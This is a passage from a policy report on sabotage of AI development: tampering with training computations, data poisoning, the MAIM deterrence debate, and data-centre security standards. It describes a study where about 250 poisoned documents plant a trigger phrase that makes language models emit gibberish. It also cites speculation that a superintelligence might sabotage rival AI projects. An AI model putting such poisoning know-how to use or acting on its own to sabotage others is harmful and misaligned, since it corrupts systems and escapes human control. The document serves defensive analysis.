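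Training tolerates small random errors, so tampering that was no larger or more frequent than natural faults would usually do no harm. Larger random errors tend to make the loss or the weights jump, and developers record both at every step.

This reasoning doesn't cover changes that repeatedly push the model in the same direction, because a consistent bias can add up over many steps, while random errors partly cancel out. Real hardware faults rarely produce such a consistent bias, so defenders can look for one. Each fault that ByteDance confirmed recurred on a single accelerator, so removing that accelerator solved the problem. If a fault appears on many machines at once or returns after the suspect hardware is removed, the cause is probably in the software.

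Checks like those of AEGIS can also detect some software problems. At ByteDance, the system once raised an alarm when a programming mistake, rather than a hardware fault, had corrupted memory. It detected the error because the same calculation gave two different results. The comparison would miss a software change that made every machine wrong in the same way. The engineers whom fast16 targeted faced the same problem with their infected computers.

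The remedy is again to repeat the calculation on equipment that doesn't share the suspect software. This is more practical for AI training because each step starts from known weights and data, so an independent machine can recalculate a random sample of steps instead of the whole run. If somebody has altered a share p of the steps, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one step in a hundred altered, 300 checks would miss the tampering about 5 percent of the time.

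The first difficulty is that the calculations must be exactly reproducible, which developers have to arrange in advance and which may slow training. Ma and colleagues showed that exact agreement is possible, at least between single machines of the same type. The second difficulty is that the independent machine must have a clean copy of the software and the data, or it will repeat the error.

A saboteur who wants only to delay training could also make machines crash. Operators who keep failure records have a good chance of noticing. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators should have about 48 failures a day, or 1,440 a month, and the monthly total would vary by about 40 by chance. A 10% increase would be hard to see on any one day, but over a month it would add about 140 failures. The records would not show whether sabotage was the cause, because a bad batch of chips could have the same effect.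 Fast restarts limit the damage from both accidental failures and this kind of sabotage.

### Poisoned training data

An air-gapped training cluster can still take in enormous amounts of text written by strangers. Developers collect much of a language model's training data from the internet, and someone then deliberately carries it across the air gap or sends it through a one-way gateway. Scanning the files for malware doesn't help, because a harmful document contains no malicious code and does its damage when the model learns from it.

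AI researchers call this data poisoning. Chinese reports use the same word for the ByteDance case, but Tian objects to it, and the published accounts describe interference with programs rather than with training data.

In October 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough for every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, they made up about one part in 600,000 of the text. The result contradicts many researchers' earlier assumption that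 an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they are trained on more text.

Models in the studies of hardware errors tolerated far more frequent disturbances because those errors were unrelated to each other. The 250 documents all contained the same pattern, and training is designed to pick up patterns that recur in the data, even rare ones.

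The experiment shows that a few documents can plant a particular reaction in a model, but not that they can make it worse in general. The models behaved normally unless the phrase appeared, so the method might be very useful to a saboteur who wanted the finished model to fail on a particular occasion, but would do little to delay a rival's progress. The researchers said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour than gibberish. Commercial models also go through further training, which might weaken a planted reaction.

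Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the reaction, because the people who run them don't know the phrase. But the poisoned documents remain in the stored training data, so once somebody suspects a particular phrase, the developers can search for it and find out where the documents came from. The engineers at Natanz had no comparable record of what had happened to their centrifuges.

### The comparison with fast16

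In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed fast16 in his newsletter, *Import AI 457*, under the heading "AI stuxnet". He suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might use such methods to stop rival systems from being created. It might regard the spread of powerful AI much as nuclear states regard the spread of nuclear weapons. He also compared fast16 to a science-fiction novel in which aliens hold back human science by disrupting physics experiments.

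Clark's comparison is about the motive for holding back somebody else's research. He does not discuss how anyone would corrupt a training run, and he relied on SentinelOne's analysis of fast16, without Symantec's more precise findings. Those details don't affect his idea, but they do affect whether fast16's method would carry over to AI training.

Nuclear simulations and AI training runs are both long calculations that nobody can check by hand. In both cases, specialists would probably suspect their own design before they suspected the computer, and machines on the same network could all be wrong in the same way.

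The software is less similar. The makers of fast16 attacked commercial programs released in fixed versions, and still had to prepare for nine or ten versions. AI companies write much of their own training software and can change it from one day to the next. Sabotage code tailored to one version could soon stop working unless its makers had continuing access or an insider's help. However, training software also depends on widely shared components, which change more slowly.

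AI developers can also check their results more easily than Iran could, if Albright is right that it relied on simulations alone. They can test a finished model on thousands of questions in a short time, which would expose severe damage but could leave a moderate loss of quality in doubt. Training also corrects itself to some extent, because each step starts from the current weights, including any errors, and adjusts them to improve the model. A simulation has no such tendency to return to the right answer.

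Once they discover the sabotage, however, AI developers may find it harder to recover. An engineer can rerun a falsified simulation on a clean computer, but a company that finds its training software compromised has to go back to the last checkpoint it trusts, which could mean repeating weeks of work on thousands of accelerators.

The closest counterpart to the simulations fast16 targeted may be the small experiments AI researchers use to decide how to build the next large model. Both guide design decisions, and a false result could lead a team to abandon a good idea. The ByteDance case also involved research projects rather than the company's main models. Small experiments take little compute, so a team can repeat the important ones on separate equipment before committing a whole cluster to the result.

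## Sabotage as deterrence between AI powers

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects, and think the threat of sabotage could keep relations stable. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. Critics share much of their worry about an AI race but doubt that sabotage can deter states the way nuclear weapons do.

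### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the argument. If only one country had AI scientists and engineers far better than any human, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival and act before it succeeded.

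Hendrycks and his colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next AI systems. A country with a lead of a few months could then pull far ahead. It could also lose control of the resulting systems, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states also have the means to interfere. The most advanced projects need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on AI.

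The proposed responses escalate in steps. States start with espionage, which they carry out anyway, and move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for escalating slowly: the rival gets several chances to back down, and the attacker can find out whether a mild method is enough. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, adds more steps, including hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables and killing leading researchers.

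### How the threat is supposed to create stability

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a rival's AI project before the project becomes dangerous. If both sides know that the other could disable their project, neither gains much by racing to build superintelligence, and both have a reason to negotiate limits. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss what would provoke sabotage, let each other verify how their data centres are used, and avoid protecting projects so heavily that the protection looks threatening. They hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable.

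The use of sabotage to deter rival AI powers has been compared with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very encouraging, since the plant at Natanz probably lost less than three months of production to Stuxnet.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 article by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was among the first objections. It complains that the original paper does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. The difference matters because states could easily sabotage each other without achieving any stability.

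They also doubt that superintelligence would bring one country dominance, because China was then only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal an American model, and could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep them usable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a six-month lead could become huge once AI systems do the research. Nobody can settle this yet, but deterrence depends on what governments believe. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

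### Seeing the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney give two reasons why a rival's AI project is much harder to judge than an incoming missile, which radar can detect. A state might hide its data centres or spread training over many sites. Even if it worked in the open, foreign observers might not be able to tell how dangerous its latest model was.

MIRI adds that the developers themselves often can't predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws. A finished model can also improve considerably with better tools or further training. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same forecast from stolen documents and overheard opinions.

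Estimates also differ on how much time a state would have to act. Abecassis thinks a recursion might finish too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. That would give a state time for a quick attack, but hardly for a new operation like Stuxnet or the first Ukrainian power cut, which took 19 months to prepare. Saboteurs would therefore need to be inside the rival's systems before the recursion began.

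Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular. The threat has to be tied to some forbidden activity, but without inspections the threatening state can't tell whether its rival is engaged in it. To get around this, it would have to threaten something else the rival values, which looks more like blackmail.

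Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help their case much, because states that can't see the danger coming, for whatever reason, can't time their threats.

### Drawing a line

Both critiques describe what strategists call salami slicing, in which a country reaches superintelligence in steps so small that none justifies an attack. The recursion that Hendrycks proposes as a red line has this problem too, because AI systems can take over research gradually.

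Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it is more careful than it would be if there were no such risk.

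The examples show that a vague threat can deter, though the untouched grid is weak evidence because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it. But a blackout and an aircraft over the border are sudden, visible events, whereas with AI research it is also uncertain whether anything has happened.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can count factories and data centres more easily than they can judge a model. But states would also have to give up, or at least postpone, much useful AI.

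### How much time sabotage would buy

A developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to the last good checkpoint, so Abecassis expects an attack on the training itself to erase some progress at best. He is also doubtful about destroying hardware by cyberattack. He notes that Stuxnet affected perhaps 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that AI hardware differs from site to site and has many owners, who could switch off the power once they noticed an attack.

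The Stuxnet figure is a poor guide to what such an attack could do, because Stuxnet's makers deliberately limited the damage. The point about switching off the power is stronger, because a fast attack is noticeable. Abecassis also reports that in two strategy games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects, but he has not yet seen a game in which it stopped either.

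A delay may not be enough to deter. Suppose a project costs C, success would be worth V, and sabotage stops the project with probability q. A state that cares only about the expected result will go ahead as long as

(1 − q)V > C

If a successful project is worth a hundred times its cost, it remains worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 99 percent of the time. Hendrycks and his colleagues describe the prize as world dominance, so by their own account V is enormous. Leaders are usually more cautious than this formula implies, as Abecassis acknowledges, and might not gamble on a project that will probably fail. But they might be less cautious if they feared that a rival would succeed first.

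The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a related problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if the rival carried out the threat, so it might as well continue the programme and hope the rival does not act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state has to divert money from research to protection, and it may choose less risky methods if rivals concentrate their threats on recursion. If it carries on regardless, everyone learns something about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but slowing a race is a much weaker result than deterrence.

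### A model of physical attacks

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much time the United States or China would lose if an enemy destroyed the chips it uses to develop AI. The model covers only physical strikes, such as missile attacks, not cyber sabotage.

The model begins with a forecast of how fast the world's compute will grow. In the model, China's share starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the United States partly closes off imports and smuggling. Software improvements count too, so a new method that halves the computation needed to train an AI system effectively doubles the available compute. The model then compares when each country would reach a given level with and without the attack.

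Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's compute has little effect on its AI timetable, because new chips keep arriving. Suppose a country's compute triples every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it but spares the chip factories. If production continues at the same rate, the country will have 2.1 times its original compute a year later, instead of 3 times.

| Time after the attack | Compute without the attack | Compute with it | How far behind |
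|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 25 months |
| 6 months | 173 | 83 | 8 months |
| 1 year | 300 | 210 | 4 months |
| 2 years | 900 | 810 | 5 weeks |

The table counts only chips. The country would also lose some software progress, because researchers need compute for their experiments. The 2026 model includes this effect.

Attacks on chip factories cause a much longer delay than attacks on data centres, up to nearly ten times as long, because most of the compute that will ever exist has yet to be built. But they work best early on, because by the time there is good evidence that AI has become dangerous, the defender already has most of the chips it needs. Attacking both data centres and factories should cause a longer delay, and also destroying 90 percent of all new compute every month should extend it further.

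No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years, which would require striking several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country. The model's author considers an attack by China almost infeasible, because China would have more targets at a greater distance and depends on chips imported from the same supply chain.

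The defender can also recover much of the loss by taking over the surviving chips. Giving nine tenths of them to the country's leading AI company nearly cancels out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack on the factories alone, that company could have more compute than before.

These estimates assume that the defender replaces its losses at any cost. The author concedes that investors might be reluctant to pay for new data centres after the old ones had been bombed, which would lengthen the delay. Attacking chip factories would also risk war, because the largest and most advanced ones are in Taiwan. An attack on them would be a direct way to start a crisis there, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to turn into war.

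Covert sabotage can waste research as well as hardware, so the result is not a reliable upper limit for cyber sabotage, even though malware is unlikely to destroy as much hardware as a missile campaign. If somebody falsified a developer's experiments for a year, as fast16 falsified simulations, all the chips would survive, but the developer might have spent the year on the wrong ideas. The model does not cover that kind of loss, and nobody has published a comparable estimate of it.

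The model's author judges a delay of one to three years too short to keep up a stalemate indefinitely. It would also satisfy Hendrycks and Khoja better, since they hope only to gain some years. It is harder to say what those years would be worth if the two countries spent them recovering from an attack and preparing for the next one.

### Hidden, hardened and isolated projects

A state that expects sabotage can protect itself. Wildeford and Delaney mention building data centres underground, spreading training over several sites, and hiding progress from rivals. Developers could also air-gap their most important clusters. The earlier cases suggest that an air gap would delay a determined attacker but not stop one, though a saboteur with only months to act may not have enough time to get past it.

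*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence is better than a race in one respect, because it slows both sides. But the paper predicts that security will improve as projects grow and states support them. If cyberattacks and other sabotage then stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and a state could no longer send a warning without starting a war.

Supporters of MAIM therefore want states to leave their AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney does not take a side, but says that someone who preferred MAIM to a race would recommend building data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and forgoing the highest level of computer security.

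This advice would be hard for a government to follow. The weaknesses that let a rival sabotage a project also let it steal the finished model, and criminals and third countries could exploit them too. The two sides would also have to stay about equally vulnerable, and neither could easily check this without the inspections that MAIM is supposed to bring about.

### Escalation

Sabotage may itself provoke a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war and do nothing. The threat of sabotage would then fail because the United States had deterred the saboteurs.

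The same two analysts describe an alternative policy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden them and hide their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear understandings between the two countries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the United States lacks a strategy for deterring attacks on its AI industry and proposes a milder version, responding with sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

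Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, because they see the country that seeks total dominance as the aggressor. They accept that most people don't yet see it that way, but expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion might change too late, or in only one of the two countries. A government that saw its data centres as ordinary businesses would regard an attack on them as unprovoked.

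Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60 percent chance that it then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, the first two steps already include that delay, so its probability is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. All three inputs are one person's judgement, but they distinguish a delay from an American concession, which the debate often conflates. They imply about a one in six chance that sabotage delays American AI by at least six months without the United States backing down.

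### Secrecy against deterrence

A threat deters only people who know about it, but covert sabotage works best when nobody suspects it. For example, fear of Stuxnet could not have led Iran to slow its enrichment before anyone there knew the worm existed.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who would be responsible. This is true when the developer expects sabotage to make a run fail. But covert sabotage hides the attack as well as the attacker, and a developer who blames a failed run on bad luck will try again.

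They also suggest that if other communication fails, early sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. For this to work, the rival has to recognise the damage as deliberate, guess who did it and understand which activity prompted it. An anonymous attack that looks like a hardware fault gives the rival none of this information. An open attack does, but it also invites retaliation.

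A state could announce that it can corrupt its rival's training runs, but it would have trouble proving it. A nuclear test shows that a weapon works without making the remaining weapons less dangerous, whereas evidence of secret access to a computer cluster helps the owner find that access. Without evidence, the rival may take the announcement for a bluff, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

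One partial solution is for a state to announce its intention but keep its means secret. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a similar approach for the United States, with a detailed, largely classified framework for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. This suits sanctions, which are no less effective when announced, but a state threatening sabotage would still have to convince rivals that it can carry out the threat while keeping its methods secret.

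A state might also sabotage a project in secret and admit it later, losing its access but gaining credibility. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then hesitate to use its own models for military purposes. A false claim takes almost no effort to make, while checking it could take months. But the claim would become less frightening each time a search found nothing.

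Publicly threatening sabotage could also cause false alarms. Large clusters fail often, and developers normally blame the hardware. If a rival government had threatened them, they might mistake a bad batch of chips for an attack, and their government might respond.

Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage intended to stop AI progress. States may not consider the matter urgent enough. Some sabotage may also have happened and been mistaken for ordinary problems, in which case it has not deterred anyone.

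### Sabotage below the level of armed attack

International law has no general rule against cyber sabotage in peacetime, according to the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen. Their analysis concerns possible American operations against Chinese AI data and appears in a post on their chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). They compare sabotage with espionage, which is also not unlawful in itself, and assess sabotage under two other rules.

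The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other unless the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or a state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen think that poisoning training data, like the great majority of cyber operations, would not amount to force.

Stuxnet is hard to classify. Many people argue that it was a use of force because it broke machines, but Corn and Jensen point out that no state, including Iran, had officially said so. That silence matters because customary international law develops partly from what states do and say. It doesn't settle the question, since governments may stay silent to keep the option of similar operations for themselves. If physical damage is the test, malware that ruined a cluster's accelerators would be close to Stuxnet, while malware that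 only made a model worse would be much further from a use of force.

Sabotage that falls short of force may still break the rule against intervention, which prohibits coercive acts concerning matters that each state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen consider the saboteur's intended outcome more important than the nature of the data. The United States could be engaging in unlawful coercion if it corrupted data to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected right. They believe a carefully limited operation could avoid this.

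Corn and Jensen do not discuss MAIM, but their analysis raises a legal problem for it. A threat to bomb data centres is a threat of force, so it would be lawful only in self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. Corn and Jensen find it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack. They were writing about AI as it stood in 2024, and might reach a different conclusion about a project on the verge of disarming a nuclear power, though even then the weapon would not yet exist.

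The rule on coercion also complicates the lower steps of the ladder. A state that tells its rival to stop a project or suffer sabotage is openly trying to dictate the rival's choices. A state that delays the project in secret has a better argument that it is not doing so, although it may still be depriving the rival of a right. Corn and Jensen caution that there is very little state practice on coercive cyber operations, so a government could not be sure that others would accept this distinction.

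## Protecting isolated AI clusters and other sensitive computers

As far as public sources show, no leading AI company trains its best models behind a strict air gap. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats an air-gapped training network as achievable by 2028 or 2029 if a company starts preparing now. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, so it is fair evidence of how far today's clusters are from isolation.

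Companies have practical reasons to keep AI clusters online. Their researchers often work far from the data centre, much of the training data comes from the internet, and customers use the finished models online. Isolation is also easy to get wrong. In 2026, several test environments that AI laboratories had believed to be isolated turned out to be connected to outside networks.

### What the Gladstone report claimed

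*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that large AI data centres are vulnerable to sabotage. Harris and Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government on AI security, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the site. The site's head of security said that getting a $2 billion facility running again would take at least six months, perhaps a year.

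The operator was describing a physical strike, which an air gap can't stop. Harris and Harris removed the method from the public version, so outsiders can't check the cost. The repair time is more credible, because it came from the person responsible for the site and some components have waiting lists several years long. The site's operators had apparently overlooked the danger, although according to the same report, simple and cheap additions would block the cheapest forms of the attack.

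Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, adds that Harris and Harris heard of two attacks on AI data centres, one in which intellectual property was stolen and another in which attackers tried and failed to disable a component whose loss would have shut the site for months. Perrigo names no company, date or attacker for either. OpenAI said the report's claims about the company's security "appear outdated". Greg Allen, an outside expert, agreed that Chinese intelligence services outmatch the companies' defences, but his example was a theft from the chip designer Nvidia.

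The public version contains little evidence of covert sabotage. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might wait until an American company had nearly built superintelligence, steal the work, and then sabotage the company in a way that China could deny. Spies who already have access could do this, but their warning is a forecast.

Harris and Harris accept that nobody can build an impenetrable data centre. They would settle for security good enough to identify an attacker, so that the victim could threaten retaliation. This is a sensible aim against covert sabotage, because such sabotage works only while the victim blames something else.

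### Security levels designed against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, is the usual benchmark for AI security. It defines five levels by the attackers that a company should be able to withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate effort, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders. A company at level 4 should withstand most standard operations by the most capable states, and a company at level 5 should withstand even their top-priority operations.

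Thiergart and colleagues describe a level 5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Stuxnet's makers spent at least that much if the disputed estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion is right.

Harris and Harris object that RAND's recommendations address the theft of weights but ignore attacks that disable or destroy computers. An owner can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave, because the weights are a very large file. At 100 kilobytes per second, a one-terabyte model would take almost four months to copy out. This limit would not slow a saboteur, who only has to get a small file in, so sabotage calls for different measures.

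The draft for level 5 is broader than RAND's report. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and they expect some states to try to stop their rivals' research. But several of their most demanding measures, such as shielded rooms and a physical limit on outgoing data, mainly prevent leaks. The draft also lets an owner choose different building rules depending on whether the main concern is theft alone or both theft and sabotage.

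An expert who works with AI companies told Harris and Harris that reaching security level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of existing sites might be impossible to upgrade. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to prepare early enough that they could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

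Official standards are at an early stage. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, found no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for AI data centres. In July 2026 NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which analyses threats and security gaps and proposes basic measures, according to a law firm's summary (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). The public could comment until 25 September (NIST, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, 2026). The agenda of a workshop that month lists talks on the level 5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a US government framework (NIST, 2026). One RAND talk was titled "Integrity First", which suggests that interest now extends beyond theft.

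### One-way gateways and inspection

A one-way gateway, or data diode, physically prevents data from flowing back. If it points outwards, the owner can send out measurements and logs without opening a path in for commands or malware. The copied logs are especially useful against covert sabotage. At the second Polish heat plant, the attackers erased most of the evidence on site, but they could not have reached copies on the far side of an outward gateway.

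A one-way gateway that only lets data in prevents stolen data from leaving by that route, but malware can enter through it as easily as any other data. Installing a gateway in each direction restores two-way contact, though the owner can inspect the traffic each way.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes data centres that combine such gateways with strict internal partitions and mathematically verified communication rules. RAND says operators could build these centres with existing technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency services and pilot projects because the centres need fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. They are meant for running finished models. Fixed software would be a far greater burden in training, where developers constantly change their programs.

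Any data that still comes in has to be inspected. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools would screen the data there, and people would review whatever the tools flagged. The owner would record which version of the tools had screened each batch, so that better tools could recheck the batch later.

Ordinary virus scans are a weak defence because they mostly find malware that is already known. The Iranian engineers at Neda scanned their computers and found nothing. A stronger method is to convert every incoming file to a simple format, such as plain text, and discard the rest. This removes the shortcuts and hidden programs that most USB malware has relied on, and it suits training data, much of which is text. It doesn't work for software updates, which have to remain programs. Owners can also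 forbid anyone to take a drive out once it has been inside. That would defeat much of the known espionage malware, which needs the drive to return, but it would not stop a saboteur.

If the tools flagged 0.1% of a billion documents and each took a minute to read, human review would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. The draft therefore allows owners to review a sample. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If the tools missed the few hundred documents needed to poison a model, reviewers would never see them.

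### Signed software and hardware attestation

A digital signature lets a computer check that a program is exactly the one someone approved. In the draft standard, the innermost part of the network, called a weight enclave, holds the most sensitive models and runs only signed programs. This rule would have had a good chance of stopping fast16, which installed its own driver. Checking the simulation program on disk would not have helped, because fast16 altered it only in memory.

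A signature proves that someone approved a program, but the program can still be harmful. Stuxnet, for example, carried a driver with a genuine Realtek signature. An attacker can also alter a program before anyone signs it, on the machine that turns source code into the finished program. To guard against this, two teams can build the program separately on different machines and compare the results bit by bit. If the results match, an attacker could have altered the program during the build only by tampering with both machines in the same way, or with something they share. The comparison wouldn't reveal malicious source code, because both builds would include it.

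Hardware attestation extends the check to the chip. When an accelerator starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key installed at the factory. Another machine compares the fingerprint with the expected value before sending the accelerator any data. The owner can then detect altered firmware even if an attacker controls the rest of the server.

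Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers do not claim the protections withstand physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add the missing features, so AI companies have to request them long before buying the chips. An attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass all its protections. Under the draft, owners test a sample of accelerators on delivery, but those tests check whether the security features work, and the features could still work on a chip with a well-made hidden change.

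Servers also contain small controllers that manage the hardware and keep running while the main machine is switched off. Harris and Harris call them a "soft underbelly" and say that the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 percent of the chips for them. Attesting only the accelerators would leave these controllers unchecked. Harris and Harris want an American alternative simple enough to audit. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, starting with the mines, which no AI company can do.

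It is hard to tell how common hardware tampering is. Lee lists a 2018 attack through the server maker Supermicro as an established case, but the companies named in the original news report denied it. A disputed case is a poor reason to rebuild an industry's supply chain, although relying on a few suppliers is a real weakness.

Requiring signed software also slows research. The draft bans interactive coding in the weight enclaves, so researchers could not change a program there and immediately see the result. To keep research moving, Thiergart and colleagues allow code without full human review in the wider isolated network, inside confined environments with few privileges. This compromise is reasonable against theft, since the weights are elsewhere, but less reassuring against sabotage, because the small experiments that guide the next model run in this less protected area.

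### Vetting and two-person control

Signatures and attestation do little against an insider who is allowed to approve software. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Visiting technicians would need an escort, which would make it harder for a contractor to connect an infected laptop unnoticed. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the models.

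Two-person control works best against someone acting alone, like the ByteDance intern. It fails if the two people collude, or if the second approves whatever the first proposes. It also does little against an honest mistake, since two loyal engineers can approve the same infected update.

Two-person control is expensive. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. Requiring two people doubles that number, and all of these employees need the highest clearance.

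Companies also can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the American government's, interviews for the more sensitive jobs, and checks every 13 to 18 months. They leave open whether this is enough without government help. Harris and Harris worry about the many Chinese citizens at American AI companies, and about anyone with family or money in China. Companies that vetted by nationality would lose much of their talent and still miss agents of other nationalities. According to the later account, the person who helped get Stuxnet into Natanz was a Dutchman with an ordinary business reason to be there.

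Ordinary grievances may be easier to spot. According to the NIST guidance behind the draft, conflicts with colleagues and lasting discontent often precede some kinds of insider crime. A manager might have prevented the ByteDance sabotage by dealing with the intern's discontent, without any security technology, though most unhappy employees do not commit sabotage.

### Cooling and power controllers

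An AI cluster needs cooling and electricity to run, and PLCs regulate both. Harris and Harris call these controllers an under-appreciated entry point for attackers. Even if the computers are perfectly air-gapped, the manufacturer of the cooling equipment may service it over the internet.

Modern management software makes it harder to separate computers from building systems. Lee describes programs that predict how AI work will affect power use and calculate how much power each server needs. These programs need information from both the computers and the building, which can create a connection between the two. Thiergart and colleagues list the separation of shared power, cooling and fire protection as an open question.

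A sudden loss of cooling would shut the cluster down, and everyone would notice. Gradual overheating would be harder to recognise because engineers might blame the extra hardware failures on a bad batch of chips. The owner has one advantage over the staff at Natanz, because the servers measure their own temperature. If those readings disagree with the cooling system's, somebody should go and look. The comparison fails only if an attacker has falsified both sets of readings or compromised the program that compares them.

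The obvious precaution is to put the building's controllers on a separate network and send their readings out through a one-way gateway. Somebody would then have to be on site to make changes and to do repairs that the manufacturer now does remotely. The owner would also lose some of the energy savings from automatic adjustment. Staff need practice running the cooling by hand, although in a densely packed data centre they may have only minutes to react. These measures do not protect off-site power lines and substations, and spare transformers can take years to arrive.

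### Repeating samples on independent machines

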